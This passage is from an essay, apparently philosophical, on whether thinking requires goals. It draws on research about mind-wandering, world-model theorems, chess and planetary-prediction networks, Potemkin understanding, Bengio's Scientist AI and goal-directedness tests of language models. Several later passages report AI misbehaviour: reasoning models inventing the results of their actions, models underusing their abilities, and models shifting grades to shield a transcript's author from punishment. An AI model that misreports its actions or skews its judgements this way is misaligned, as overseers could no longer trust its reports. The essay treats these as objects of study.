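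Whether a fifth is a large share depends on how people spend their time. If a physicist spends a third of her waking day away from her work in this sense and has a fifth of her ideas then, she has only half as many ideas per hour as during the rest of the day. Gable and colleagues also found that ideas about problems on which people were stuck were about twice as likely to come during mind-wandering as ideas about problems on which they were making steady progress (26 per cent against 14 in the first group they studied). Mind-wandering might help people get unstuck, or people who are stuck might spend more time doing other things, which would make their next idea more likely to come then.

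Even clear evidence that mind-wandering is beneficial wouldn't establish that human thought must always serve a goal. Sneezing clears the nose, but people don't sneeze in order to clear it. To show that a wandering thought serves a goal, researchers would have to show that it occurred *because* it might help.

### Play and invented goals

In 2022 Samadi Galpayage, Lars Chittka and their colleagues reported that bumblebees roll small wooden balls for no apparent reward. The bees could walk straight along a path to their food, but many turned aside to an area with balls and rolled one. One bee did this 117 times. Other bees learned that a chamber of one colour contained balls and one of another colour was empty. They later preferred the colour of the chamber that had held the balls, even though the balls were gone.

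Rolling a ball may involve very little thought. But if even a bee will do something that brings it no food, safety or mate, it would be surprising if everything a person thinks about served a practical end. The optimisation view doesn't require practical ends, though, because a bee could have the goal of rolling balls. Children often make things hard for themselves when they play, and they too could have a goal in doing so. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz found that four- and five-year-olds who took the efficient route when they simply needed to get something went to unnecessary trouble when they were playing.

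*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) suggests that even foolish or unachievable goals are valuable because they give people a structure for thinking and planning. Suppose a girl decides to cross the living room without touching the floor. She has to judge whether she can jump from the sofa to a cushion, and whether the cushion will slide. She may discover that it slides less on the rug. None of this would have occurred to her if she had walked across the room.

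The girl's thinking is goal-directed, so this kind of play supports the necessity claim. But she doesn't want anything on the other side of the room. She has adopted a goal, and deliberately chosen a difficult one, to give herself something to think about, whereas the optimisation view treats thinking as a means of reaching goals. Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, concludes that people treat goals as valuable constraints on their reasoning. If so, how efficiently someone reaches a goal can't be the only measure of how well they are thinking, because it leaves out whether the goal was worth setting.

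### A search that ignored its target

Even when there is a definite goal, aiming at it isn't always the best way to reach it. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in 2011 with simulated robots in a maze. Their program tried out many robots, kept the most promising, made small random changes to them and tried again. One version judged the robots by how close they finished to the goal. The other ignored where the goal was and judged them by how far they finished from where earlier robots had ended up.

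The harder of their two mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal. Robots selected for getting close to the goal got stuck in them, like James's iron filings pressed against the card. The search for the goal succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs, selecting robots at random succeeded in 4, and the search for novelty succeeded in 39. In the easier maze both searches usually worked, but the search for novelty took about 18,000 trials on average and the search for the goal about 56,000.

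Searching for novelty doesn't always work so well. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the maze, robots could keep finding new places outside it, and the search rarely reached the goal. It had succeeded in the closed maze partly because the robots had a limited number of places to go.

This is good evidence that a thinker can do better by following what is interesting than by always aiming at a target. But the program still selected robots by a score, so the result isn't evidence of thinking without a goal. A defender of the necessity claim can fairly say that the program was pursuing novelty, since we can measure novelty and use it to predict which robots the program will keep.

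### Hidden goals, learning and limited resources

Defenders of the optimisation view can try to treat human curiosity in the same way, by saying that people who think without a practical purpose are trying to learn. In 2012 Celeste Kidd and her colleagues found that infants of seven and eight months were more likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising than from events in between, as we would expect if they wanted to learn, since there is little to learn from what is obvious or baffling. But learning doesn't explain everything. The woman on the bench already knows her proof, and Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz say that many of the goals people pursue seem to have little to do even with gaining information. If we count remembering a schoolfriend's laugh as learning because *any* thought might teach us something, calling a thought learning no longer explains why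 we have it.

Another reply is that aimless thoughts have a hidden goal. *Why does the mind wander* quotes a proposal by the philosopher Joshua Shepherd that when what a person is doing isn't rewarding enough, the part of the mind that controls attention starts looking for something better. According to the proposal, we experience this search as unintentional mind-wandering. This implies that minds should wander less when people are doing something more rewarding, and should settle when they find a more attractive goal. If either prediction failed, there would be less reason to believe the proposal.

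Such a theory has to explain mind-wandering better than the simpler idea that one thing reminds us of another. In the Chinese study, people could identify what had set their thoughts wandering in 88 per cent of cases, and about half of these cues were other thoughts. Shepherd's proposal may explain why a bored person's mind wanders, but it would need to be developed further to explain why her mind wanders to a friend's laugh and not to next week's holiday. The hidden goal would also belong to a process in the person's brain, and she might not recognise the goal as hers.

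Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed a third reply, which they call *resource-rational analysis*. People have limited time, memory and attention, so thinking that looks poor may be the best use of what they have. A researcher who uses this method first states what problem the mind is solving and how much of these resources each mental operation uses, then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do.

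Suppose you have to estimate the price of a used car. The error in your first guess will cost you \$16 on average, and each second of further thought halves that expected loss. If a second of your time is worth \$3, the total expected cost is \$16 if you stop at once, \$11 after one second, \$10 after two and \$11 after three. It is best to stop after two seconds, even though you can still expect to lose \$4 through error. If your time is worth only \$1.50 a second, it is best to stop after three. Weighing time against accuracy in this way could explain why people's estimates often stay too close to the first number they think of. Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues tested the idea and found that people stayed closer to that number when time was more expensive and moved further from it when mistakes were more expensive.

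In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly use a similar argument to explain why people stick with goals after better ones appear. Constantly reconsidering goals would use up attention, and a settled goal protects a person from distraction. Both explanations are informative if researchers fix the costs beforehand. If they can add a new cost or benefit whenever people do something unexpected, they can call any thought optimal. For example, calling daydreams a good use of spare attention requires evidence of what people gain from them, and that evidence is weaker than it once seemed because of the attempts to repeat Baird's experiment.

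A better example of a hidden purpose comes from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argued in 2011 that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge other people's arguments. By "reasoning" they mean thinking about reasons, which is only part of thinking. Their theory would explain why people who reason alone mostly find arguments for what they already believe, since those arguments help them persuade others. If they are right, people should also reason much better when they can argue with one another.

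The evidence fits this well. In a standard puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people have to say which ones they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. In one study, fewer than a tenth of students solved a puzzle of this kind alone, compared with about three quarters of the groups that discussed it. In another, Mercier and his colleagues showed people their own arguments as if they were someone else's. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected arguments they had given a few minutes before.

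This theory explains thinking that looks careless as serving a goal, and it leads to predictions that few people would have made without it. But it concerns what reasoning is *for*, which may differ from what a person is using it to do. A judge who writes down the best arguments against her own ruling is trying to find out whether she is wrong. A man who lies awake composing the perfect reply to a colleague who died years ago is doing what Mercier and Sperber would expect, but he has nobody left to persuade and may not be trying to achieve anything else.

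## Whether success at a goal requires understanding

Someone who can get to any address in a city, whichever roads are closed, must know a lot about how its streets connect. If achieving many goals always requires this kind of knowledge, the optimisation view and the view that thinking is understanding will usually count the same systems as thinkers. The two views would still differ on a system that understood the world but pursued no goals.

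### What a controller has to know

In 1970 the systems theorists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that responds to a system's states to control the result, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby assumed that the best regulators make the result as predictable as possible, and proved that the simplest of these always respond to a given state in the same way. They called this match between states and responses a model.

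The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regulator could count as good by giving the same response to every state. For example, if a gardener never turns on the greenhouse heating, the tomatoes will die. That result is perfectly predictable, and the gardener needn't know anything about greenhouses to produce it.

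Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and can reach from any other. Each action has a fixed chance of leading from one state to another. The agent receives goals such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", which can have many steps and can offer a choice between routes. The agent can work in any way inside, as long as it succeeds reasonably often, compared with the best possible agent, at every goal of up to n steps.

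They show that anyone who can watch such an agent choose can work out how its world behaves. If p is the true chance that an action has a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best agent. Suppose p is 0.7. If the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible on goals of up to 50 steps, the estimate is off by at most about 0.1. If it does only a tenth as well as possible but can attempt goals of 500 steps, the limit is about the same. So even a clumsy agent must have absorbed a lot about its world if it sometimes succeeds at very long tasks.

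In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot faces a door that sticks, and a push opens it 70 per cent of the time. The robot raises a green or red flag, then pushes ten times. With green, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times, and with red, if the door opens r times or fewer. Green is much the better bet when r is 2, and red is much better when r is 9. As r increases, a robot that always picks the better bet will switch from green to red when r reaches 7. It would switch there only if the chance of the door opening were between about 64 and 74 per cent. With a hundred pushes, the range would be only about one percentage point wide.

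The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next moment. If the robot just wants the door open after its next action, it has to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. It will push whether the chances of success are 70 per cent for pushing and 20 per cent for pulling, or 99 and 98. Richens and colleagues prove that the chances can't be worked out from such an agent's choices, whatever set of one-step goals it is given.

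They also tested the method on simulated agents in worlds with 20 states and five possible actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered fairly accurate models, which improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents with a narrower range of goals.

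The theorem is a serious problem for the idea that a robot can constantly check the world instead of having a model of it. The agent in the theorem sees the whole state of its world at every step, but it still needs to have learned what its actions lead to.

### From a model to understanding

A "model" in this sense may be much less than understanding. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and other things. Richens and colleagues show that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct its world. They state that this doesn't establish what the agent knows or that it uses the information to plan.

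The theorem would also apply to an enormous table that listed a good action for every goal and every history. A researcher could look up the same bets in the table and work out from its entries how often the door opens. If Block is right that such a table doesn't think, containing a world model isn't enough for thinking.

The model can also leave out how things depend on one another. Suppose a machine has a lamp and a fan that always change at the same instant. An agent can plan well if it knows how likely each combination is, even if it doesn't know whether the lamp controls the fan or the fan controls the lamp. If someone unscrewed the lamp, the agent would need to know which controls which. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world. Understanding includes handling altered cases, so the theorem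 doesn't show that success at a goal requires understanding.

Rare events are another gap. In the 50-step example, if an action had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the door, the error could be nearly seven times that chance, so the agent might not know that the door can break.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes understanding as only one way to achieve reliable competence, which depends on having a mental model sensitive to the structure of a subject. If so, to find out whether a system understands, researchers need tasks on which understanding and the other ways would produce different results.

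### Chess without search

Chess programs used to win by searching through possible sequences of moves. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on ten million games in which Stockfish, a program that searches this way, had evaluated the moves. The network scored each legal move in a single step, without calculating any replies, and played the highest-scoring one. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength.

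When the chess model was winning easily, it could rate several moves as equally good and might keep playing such moves without ever giving checkmate. The researchers let Stockfish help in those positions. A person who understood that the point was to checkmate the king wouldn't need this help, even if she played far worse.

Search contributed to the network's success, but Stockfish had done the searching beforehand. The network was close to a pure learned policy, a trained mapping from situations to good actions. But even a network without a search program may look ahead. Also in 2024, Erik Jenner and his colleagues examined the network in another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, using positions in which the benefit of the best move only appears later. From the network's internal state, a simple program could identify the move it should make *after* the opponent's reply with 92 per cent accuracy.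 When the researchers altered what the network had stored about the square where that later move would land, the network became much worse at finding the first move.

So a rating doesn't show whether a network considers the future, and neither does the absence of a search program. Jenner's experiment is better evidence than the rating because he changed something inside the network and its choice changed.

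### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet that depends on their masses and weakens with the square of the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learned to predict planets' positions would also discover Newton's law of force.

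Researchers trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of new orbits accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples. If the network had already learned the law of gravity, it should have needed few examples, but it predicted the forces poorly.

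In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used another program to find the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples, and in three of those formulas the force didn't depend on distance. When they did the same with a program that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

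The results with the board game Othello were similar. Networks that had learned from lists of moves suggested a legal move at least nine times out of ten. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces while still getting the set of legal moves exactly right. It had kept track of as much of the board as it needed to identify the legal next moves.

This fits what Richens and colleagues found about short-sighted agents. Predicting a planet's next position or the next move in a game is a one-step task, and their theorem gives no reason to expect a system that succeeds at such a task to have a full model.

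Later work suggests that the experiment's set-up was partly to blame. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring labels stood for neighbouring places. The network never learned an accurate map of space, which it needed to calculate distances. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary coordinates instead, and added small errors to them during training so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes.

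A network given the last 100 positions then learned to fit ellipses. Its internal state recorded their length and width almost perfectly, but the forces less well. When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, it recorded the forces almost perfectly and the length and width less well. Two positions were too few for it to fit a curve.

The network with the ellipses predicted better, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to small errors than a force calculated from two. Anyone who judged the networks by their scores would therefore choose the ellipse network over the force network. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that had learned the forces could predict well in situations unlike its training. This is plausible, since an ellipse doesn't show what happens if a second star passes by. They also found the forces by searching the network for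 them, but a network can record something without using it.

To succeed at a task, a system seems to have to learn whatever the task can't be done without. If there is an easier way, the system may take it, and the researchers had to block the easier way before gravity appeared.

### Defining a concept and using it

Language models can often explain Newton's law well, so a better question is whether they can use what they explain. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. It correctly answered that alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill a gap in such a poem, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it said no.

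One argument is that a few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define and write haiku that way. A correct definition from a person is therefore evidence that they can also use the concept. If a machine can go wrong in ways that no person would, the same definition is much weaker evidence.

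Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the time both at producing an example of it and at editing one. Their score for recognising examples was 55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is guesswork, which means they got about 28 per cent wrong.

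These failures are striking, but people would also find some of the tasks hard. One task was to judge whether internet forum posts showed particular psychological biases, and experts decided the right answers. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with an expert about whether a stranger's complaint about her boyfriend is an example of it. The rhyme is a clearer case, because GPT-4o contradicted itself.

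More recent tests have found similar gaps, though not consistently. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can say what a person knows and whether they can use this to predict or judge what the person does. For example, a model might say that a shopper can't know the biscuits in a sealed packet are mouldy, then predict that she will complain to the cashier. On one set of questions, models scored 21 to 72 percentage points lower at applying the knowledge than at stating it. On a second set, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at applying the knowledge. Asking the questions differently closed part of the gap, so in some cases the models had the knowledge but didn't use it.

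*BrainBench* (2026) includes the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is usually sensible for a short trip, but here you need to bring the car. Models averaged only 40 per cent on questions of this type, although they have the information that a car wash needs a car.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) reports that a language model can choose effective actions while wrongly explaining why they work, and can diagnose a problem correctly without being able to solve it. Its explanations sound equally coherent in both cases. Fluent explanations and successful actions are therefore each poor evidence of understanding by themselves.

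*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews many such findings and describes the models' understanding as real but uneven. Models trained only on text arrange colour names much as human vision arranges the colours, which is one reason to call their understanding real. But a model that has learned who a celebrity's mother is may be unable to name the celebrity when given the mother's name. This looks more like understanding that stops where a person's would continue than like an absence of understanding.

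### A proof nobody had written

Most of these tests use problems that people find easy. The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to explain away. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discusses the best known, in which an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt in May.

The problem is to place points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Four points can make five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. With more points, a square grid does well. Paul Erdős found that if the grid's spacing is chosen carefully, the number of pairs per point grows without limit as points are added, though extremely slowly. In 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, in the sense that for large enough n, the number of pairs among n points is below n^1.1, n^1.01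 and every other fixed power of n above 1.

The model proved him wrong. It showed that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of points in which the number of pairs exceeds the number of points raised to that exponent. Mathematicians had worked on the question for 80 years without settling it, so the answer wasn't in the training data. A proof also gives the reasons for its conclusion, unlike a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and a single bad step would have invalidated it.

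Some researchers still doubt that models reason their way to such results. According to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks they do something between matching patterns and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, when the words barely matter. His laboratory found that replacing correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't make a model worse at a reasoning task. Another team found that rows of dots could replace written steps, and a third found that 30 to 60 per cent of a model's steps had little effect on its answer.

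Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that the model reasons as a human would, and that some of the best-known criticism describes faults that newer models don't have. Researchers on both sides accept that findings about small, open models may not apply to the most advanced ones. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought behind the proof, so outsiders can't check how closely the proof followed from the original chain of thought.

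These experiments are good evidence that a chain of thought may not accurately show how a model reached its answer, but much weaker evidence that the model didn't understand the answer. Human mathematicians also depend on remembered techniques, and often can't say where an idea came from. If "retrieval" includes combining known techniques into an argument that nobody had found in 80 years, it also includes much of mathematicians' thinking.

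The proof is therefore good evidence that the model understood how the parts of *this* problem depend on one another. Researchers could learn more by changing the problem, for example by measuring distance in blocks along a grid of streets, and asking which parts of the argument still hold. Given the car wash example, they shouldn't assume that the model's understanding extends very far beyond mathematics.

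People can now succeed in mathematics without understanding it. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it significantly easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI tools are doing nearly all the work on a growing number of conference-quality papers. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

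An author who submits a model's work without understanding it has pursued and achieved a goal, but any understanding belongs to the model or to nobody. STOC's committee wants speakers who can answer questions, so its *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to present the work on video for 20 to 30 minutes and show their own understanding. If Mancoridis and colleagues are right, the video is a sensible test of understanding for people but would be a much worse one for the AI.

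### Understanding without steering

If understanding something counts as thinking about it, a system that understood things without pursuing goals would be a counterexample to the claim that thinking requires pursuing goals. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* suggests that such systems are easy to find. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate two separate abilities when they define intelligence as prediction and steering. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a journey will take without driving the car.

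Critics of the necessity claim need an example of something that understands as much as the economist but has as few goals as Google Maps. The economist doesn't steer the market, but she does steer her own research, deciding which figures to collect and which theory to drop. Google Maps may have no goals, but it isn't obvious that it understands traffic.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it, but have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the data and estimate how probable each theory is. Another would use all the theories together to answer questions. Suppose a beekeeper has lost a hive and asks if a treatment for mites would save the one next to it. The system might give a probability of 0.7 to mites as the cause, in which case the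 treatment works 90 per cent of the time, and 0.3 to a pesticide, in which case the hive survives 20 per cent of the time. It could then calculate the treated hive's chance of survival as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, without having the goal of saving the hive.

Bengio's proposal is mainly aimed at safety, because a machine that wants nothing has no reason to deceive or resist people. It also fits some accounts of understanding. According to the philosopher Alison Hills, as Walters summarises her, someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusions in the original case and in similar ones. A system could do all of this when asked without wanting to bring anything about.

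The theorem about world models doesn't count against the Scientist AI proposal either. It shows that successful agents must contain world models, which leaves open whether a system could have a world model without being an agent. Deciding what to do requires a goal as well as a model, so an ambulance driver and a burglar could use the same model of a city. But this also means that turning a Scientist AI into an agent might take little more than giving it a goal and a way to act.

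Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also counts against this proposal, since they hold that designing experiments and choosing what to think about are already forms of steering. In their online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they add that real AI systems don't have separate parts for predicting and steering, so engineers couldn't simply leave one out.

Reason answers that a system without goals will be unable to make some predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but it still wouldn't control the weather. This is right about the weather, though it concedes that the best predictor would have to act. Bengio could reply that people can run the experiments. The system would only predict which experiment would be most informative, just as it answers any other question.

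Choosing which thoughts to think is harder to hand over to people, because it happens throughout the work. A predictor might avoid some of this choosing by learning to answer many questions in a single step. The chess network finds strong moves without searching in a similar way, because Stockfish did the searching during training. But this works only if something else has done the searching first. For a problem that nobody has solved, such as Erdős's, the system would probably have to try an approach, judge how it was going and perhaps give it up. That process is a search with an aim, even if the aim is only to find the answer.

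Whether it refutes Bengio depends on what we count as a goal. Working on a question until one has an answer is a goal in a fairly strict sense, since it lets us predict what the system will do when an approach fails. That might be enough to save the necessity claim. But this goal is about the system's own calculations. A system can have it and still be indifferent to everything outside those calculations, and that indifference is what Bengio needs for safety.

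To show that understanding doesn't require steering the world, those who hold this view would have to build a system that explains new problems and handles altered cases as well as the best agents do. They would also have to show that it doesn't choose its answers for their effects. Suppose it has to forecast whether a bank will fail, and newspapers will publish the forecast. A forecast of failure would almost certainly come true, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. A forecast of survival would probably come true too, but less certainly. If the system predicted failure because that forecast was more likely to be right, it would be steering the world.

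Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that systems built only to predict stop improving at some level of difficulty, while agents with the same data and computing power keep improving. Or they could show that training a system to predict well enough makes it start to pursue outcomes in the world, even if nobody gives it a goal.

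## How current AI systems compare with animals and people as agents

A rat can feed itself without being told to, while an AI agent usually does nothing until someone gives it a task. But the AI agent can then do things a rat can't, such as repair a computer program. It isn't obvious which of them is more of an agent, and several researchers think we shouldn't expect a single answer.

### Profiles of agency

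Dung rates agents separately on five dimensions: how far they pursue goals, whether they act and learn on their own initiative, how much they can change the world unaided, how far ahead they plan, and whether they act for reasons they can examine. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, score very low on changing the world and as high as anyone on the other four. On a single scale, we would have to decide how much less of an agent the paralysis makes them, which doesn't seem a sensible question.

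In 2024 Dung also gave language models a very low score for their ability to change the world, because by themselves they only produce text for people to act on. That limit no longer applies to AI agents, whose scaffolding lets them run commands and send messages directly.

Other profiles use different dimensions. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who are interested in how to govern AI, include in their profile how complex an agent's goals are and how many kinds of task it can handle. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, who share the enactivists' view that agents must maintain themselves, conclude that language models aren't agents.

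The table below uses the seven capacities from Chai and Railton's paper, updated in July 2026, and gives a reason for each entry.

| Capacity | Sponge larva | Rat | Adult human | AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representing its surroundings | Minimal: responds to light and threats | Yes: brain cells track where it is | Yes: can describe places it has never seen | Yes: works out the rules of unfamiliar games |
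| Having goals | Minimal: swims to light, then finds a place to anchor | Yes: works less for food it no longer wants | Yes: can also question its goals | Yes, but a user usually supplies them |
| Attaching expected values to actions | Not needed to explain what it does | Yes: combines what a lever produces with what the food is now worth | Yes: avoids a choice after a warning that it will cost money | Probably: changes its answers when told they will have different consequences |
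| Deciding | Minimal: settles in a suitable spot | Yes: chooses a path at a fork | Yes: chooses between careers | Yes: chooses which tool or move to use |
| Planning | No: has only the precursor of a nervous system | Some: brain activity runs ahead along each path | Yes: trains for months before a marathon | Yes: wins games that take many moves |
| Learning from unexpected results | Not needed to explain what it does | Yes: relearns a maze after the food moves | Yes: changes a recipe when the bread doesn't rise | Yes during a task, but often not between tasks |
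| Acting without outside control | Yes: nobody directs it | Yes: looks for food unprompted | Yes: takes up new projects unprompted | Partly: works alone once someone has started it |

The evidence is better for some entries than for others. Wong distinguishes researchers who look for agency by examining a system's inner workings, as a physiologist would, from those who watch what it does, as a field biologist would. The rat's entries rest on both kinds of evidence. The larva's rest mainly on its behaviour, so two of them record only that there is no need to suppose it has the capacity. Most of the human entries come from everyday life, and hardly anyone would dispute them.

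On planning, the AI agent is much more like a person than like a larva. But the larva does better in the last row because it swims without being told to. The entry on learning also leaves out a large difference between the AI agent and the rat. A rat that learns a maze will probably still know it the next day. An AI agent may learn a game's rules while playing, but its weights usually stay the same, so it won't remember the rules the next day unless someone has saved its notes. Chai and Railton describe newer methods that let models adapt their reasoning while they work, which may reduce this difference.

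### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write one token at a time, so people used to argue that they couldn't plan what they were going to say. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic tested this by having Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit".

Researchers examined a language model's internal activity as it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. They found that it represented "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhymed with the first line, before it began writing the second. This suggests that the model planned its rhyme, rather than writing most of the line and then looking for a word that rhymed. When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they instead added activity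 for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although that doesn't rhyme with the first line.

When the researchers changed which ending the model represented, it chose different words to get there. The same sort of experiment would show whether a rat uses the paths its brain represents at a fork. In this small case, the model was goal-directed in the strict sense, because it chose its words according to the ending they would lead to.

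Changing the last word of the line in advance changed the words before it, which is evidence against the claim that language models can't plan because they produce one word at a time. But a plan for one line of verse is very short, and the finding doesn't show that the model compared "rabbit" with "habit", since both could have been active without any comparison.

### How hard a model tries

An agent can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two. It defines goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, so a weak model that fully uses its abilities can score as high as a strong one.

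In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Measurements were typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, but the model could take as many as it liked. In a separate test, the researchers gave the model nothing to do except estimate the height of a block. They used its accuracy there to calculate how well it could do at the tower task if it took the same care. The score is

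(actual result − result of random choice) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choice)

Two randomly chosen blocks have an average combined height of 15 centimetres. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average only 15.9. It gains 0.9 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.8, so it scores 0.5. A model with worse measuring skills that could average at most 15.9 would score 1 for the same towers.

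Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Every model measured less when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and most didn't fully use their abilities. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. It measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it went ahead without them and didn't find the best arrangement.

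The model's apparent laziness could also have come from pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. Similarly, a cook who is late for a train weighs the flour less carefully, though she still wants the cake to rise. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

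The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that how hard a model tries is a fairly stable trait. The scores are out of date, because the researchers tested models from 2025 and earlier, and today's agents finish much longer tasks. The researchers also had to leave out the reasoning models of the time, which often invented the results of their actions. The method is still useful, because a success score alone can't show whether a model failed from lack of effort or lack of ability.

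### Preferences and scattered errors

If AI systems have goals, their choices should be consistent with each other. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Larger models gave more consistent answers than smaller ones, and less often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers concluded that models develop something like a system of values as they become more capable, including some values that nobody intended.

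Critics doubt that these answers show what a model values. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the results of such surveys can depend heavily on small details, such as how a question presents its options and whether it allows a neutral answer. A person forced to choose between two strangers' lives could name the same one each time without thinking that life is worth more.

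A model can also give consistent answers about its preferences without having a goal. A man might tell every interviewer that he prefers hiking to television but never go hiking. Researchers therefore have to check whether a model's stated preferences affect what it does.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers asked models to grade transcripts. When the researchers told the models that a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models judged the transcripts positively about 74 per cent of the time. The models then graded the same transcripts with no memory of the first round, after the researchers told them that a positive judgement would lead to punishment. This time, 3 per cent of the judgements were positive.

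The reviewer, who had argued that nobody had shown that a capable AI must want things, took this as a sign that models adjust their behavior to the consequences they expect. The result resembles experiments in which pressing a lever starts to delay food instead of producing it. But the models learned the consequences from a sentence, which they might have taken as a hint about which grade the researchers wanted. Researchers could test this by telling the models that positive transcripts go in a blue folder and negative ones in a red folder. If the grades changed nearly as much, the models would probably be responding to the hint rather than trying to protect anyone.

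In 2026 Alexander Hägele and his colleagues studied the mistakes AI models make when they attempt the same task many times. *The Hot Mess of AI* divides these mistakes into a consistent part, which a model repeats on every attempt, and a part that varies between attempts. It defines incoherence as the varying part's share of the total error. A system competently pursuing the wrong goal should make mostly consistent mistakes.

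Suppose a darts player's throws land 3 centimetres to the left of the bullseye on average, with a typical scatter of 4 centimetres. Squaring both numbers and adding them gives 9 + 16 = 25. Scatter accounts for 16 of the 25, so the player's incoherence is 64 per cent.

Hägele and colleagues found that models became more incoherent as they spent longer reasoning and took more actions. Larger models were usually more coherent on easy tasks, but not reliably on hard ones. The researchers suggest that failures of very capable AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a bad goal.

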